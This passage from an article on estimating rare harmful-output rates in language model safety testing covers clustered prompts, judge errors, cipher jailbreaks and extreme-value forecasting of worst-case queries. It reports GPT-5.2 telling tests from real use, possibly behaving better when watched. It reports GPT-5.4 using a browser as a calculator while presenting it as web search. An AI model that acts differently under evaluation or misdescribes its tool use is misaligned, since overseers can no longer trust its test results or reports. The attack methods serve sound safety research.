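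The tester must also count only independent attempts as separate trials. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. By this standard, the 198,000 queries that attackers sent to Anthropic's final classifier system count as far fewer trials.

### Which assumptions a new attack breaks

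Benchmark prompts are often not independent because their writers produce many from the same template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation. Writing more versions of the same 52 templates would help less than writing new templates, because by this formula the versions can never count as more than 520 independent prompts.

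Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on many versions of school maths problems. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Random sampling still gives a valid limit on the failure rate in such a case, but estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about ten million trials. Kim and colleagues instead learned which inputs tended to fail, sampled those more often and corrected for the extra sampling. This cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. But the method needs some failures to learn from, so it offers little help to a tester who has found none.

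The assumption of a fixed rate fails when attackers ask repeatedly or change their wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewrites of one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

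A judge's mistakes are easier to correct for if they are random. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If a judge misses that share at random, 520 clean results count as about 397, and the upper limit rises to about 0.75%. But if the judge cannot recognise some kind of harm, it will miss every example of it, even in a larger test.

More prompts also don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The model can therefore tell the difference, though it may not always act on it. If it behaves better during tests, every additional test prompt has the same bias.

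The failure rate measured in a test may no longer apply once a new attack appears. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in plain language but complies when the request is in a certain cipher. A test with no failures on 520 plain requests gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and one on five million gives 0.00006%. Both limits may be correct for plain requests, but once attackers discover the cipher, they will use it every time and succeed every time. The larger test measured the plain-language rate more precisely, but that rate no longer describes the attacks. Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another unless something links the two.

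OpenAI's results show how little we can learn about real use from a test with no failures. Its Challenging Prompts test consists of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Four successive GPT-5 models all had a 0.0% failure rate for extremist content on it, but the measured rates in ChatGPT traffic were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The test may have been unrepresentative, or too small to detect such low rates. A time-ordered test at least includes attacks that the designers had not seen.

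### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

The rule of three treats a prompt that almost caused a failure the same as one that was never close to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use how close each query comes to causing a failure to predict failures at a larger scale. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the behaviour in question, and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and extend the line to rarer queries.

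In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by 0.5:

| Number of queries | Highest expected score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A tester who drew one response to each of the 1,000 queries might well see no failures. Yet according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include one query that produces harm about a fifth of the time. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that CLEVER also uses.

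Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Its average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

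Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than judging many sampled answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In all the tests, Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

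Angell and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how probable it would have been from the original. This requires access to the model's parameters. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was easy. They randomly divided 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests into test and deployment sets, so nearly every request appeared in both.

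Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a much less favourable case. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that this can happen when the test set is missing a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, only 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised by computer, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts.

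Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in their experiment. The training also worked when the test and deployment prompts came from different families, but only because it included samples from both. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't show that a forecast is safe to use just by showing that the test prompts closely resemble real ones.

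In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid extrapolation by moving in stages towards prompts that cause more severe behaviour and tracking how rare those prompts are. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated the probability of extremely long replies, including from models whose parameters they could not see. But they generated the prompts artificially, and the probabilities changed substantially with a different generator. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

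Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for how often the model used the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service.

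They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Sampling more dangerous conversations might help, but not if the failure depends on a new capability that nobody used in the old conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update forecasts after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic. A developer could then notice a new kind of attack once people start using it, perhaps before it succeeds. But an attack that works on the first try would leave no time to react.
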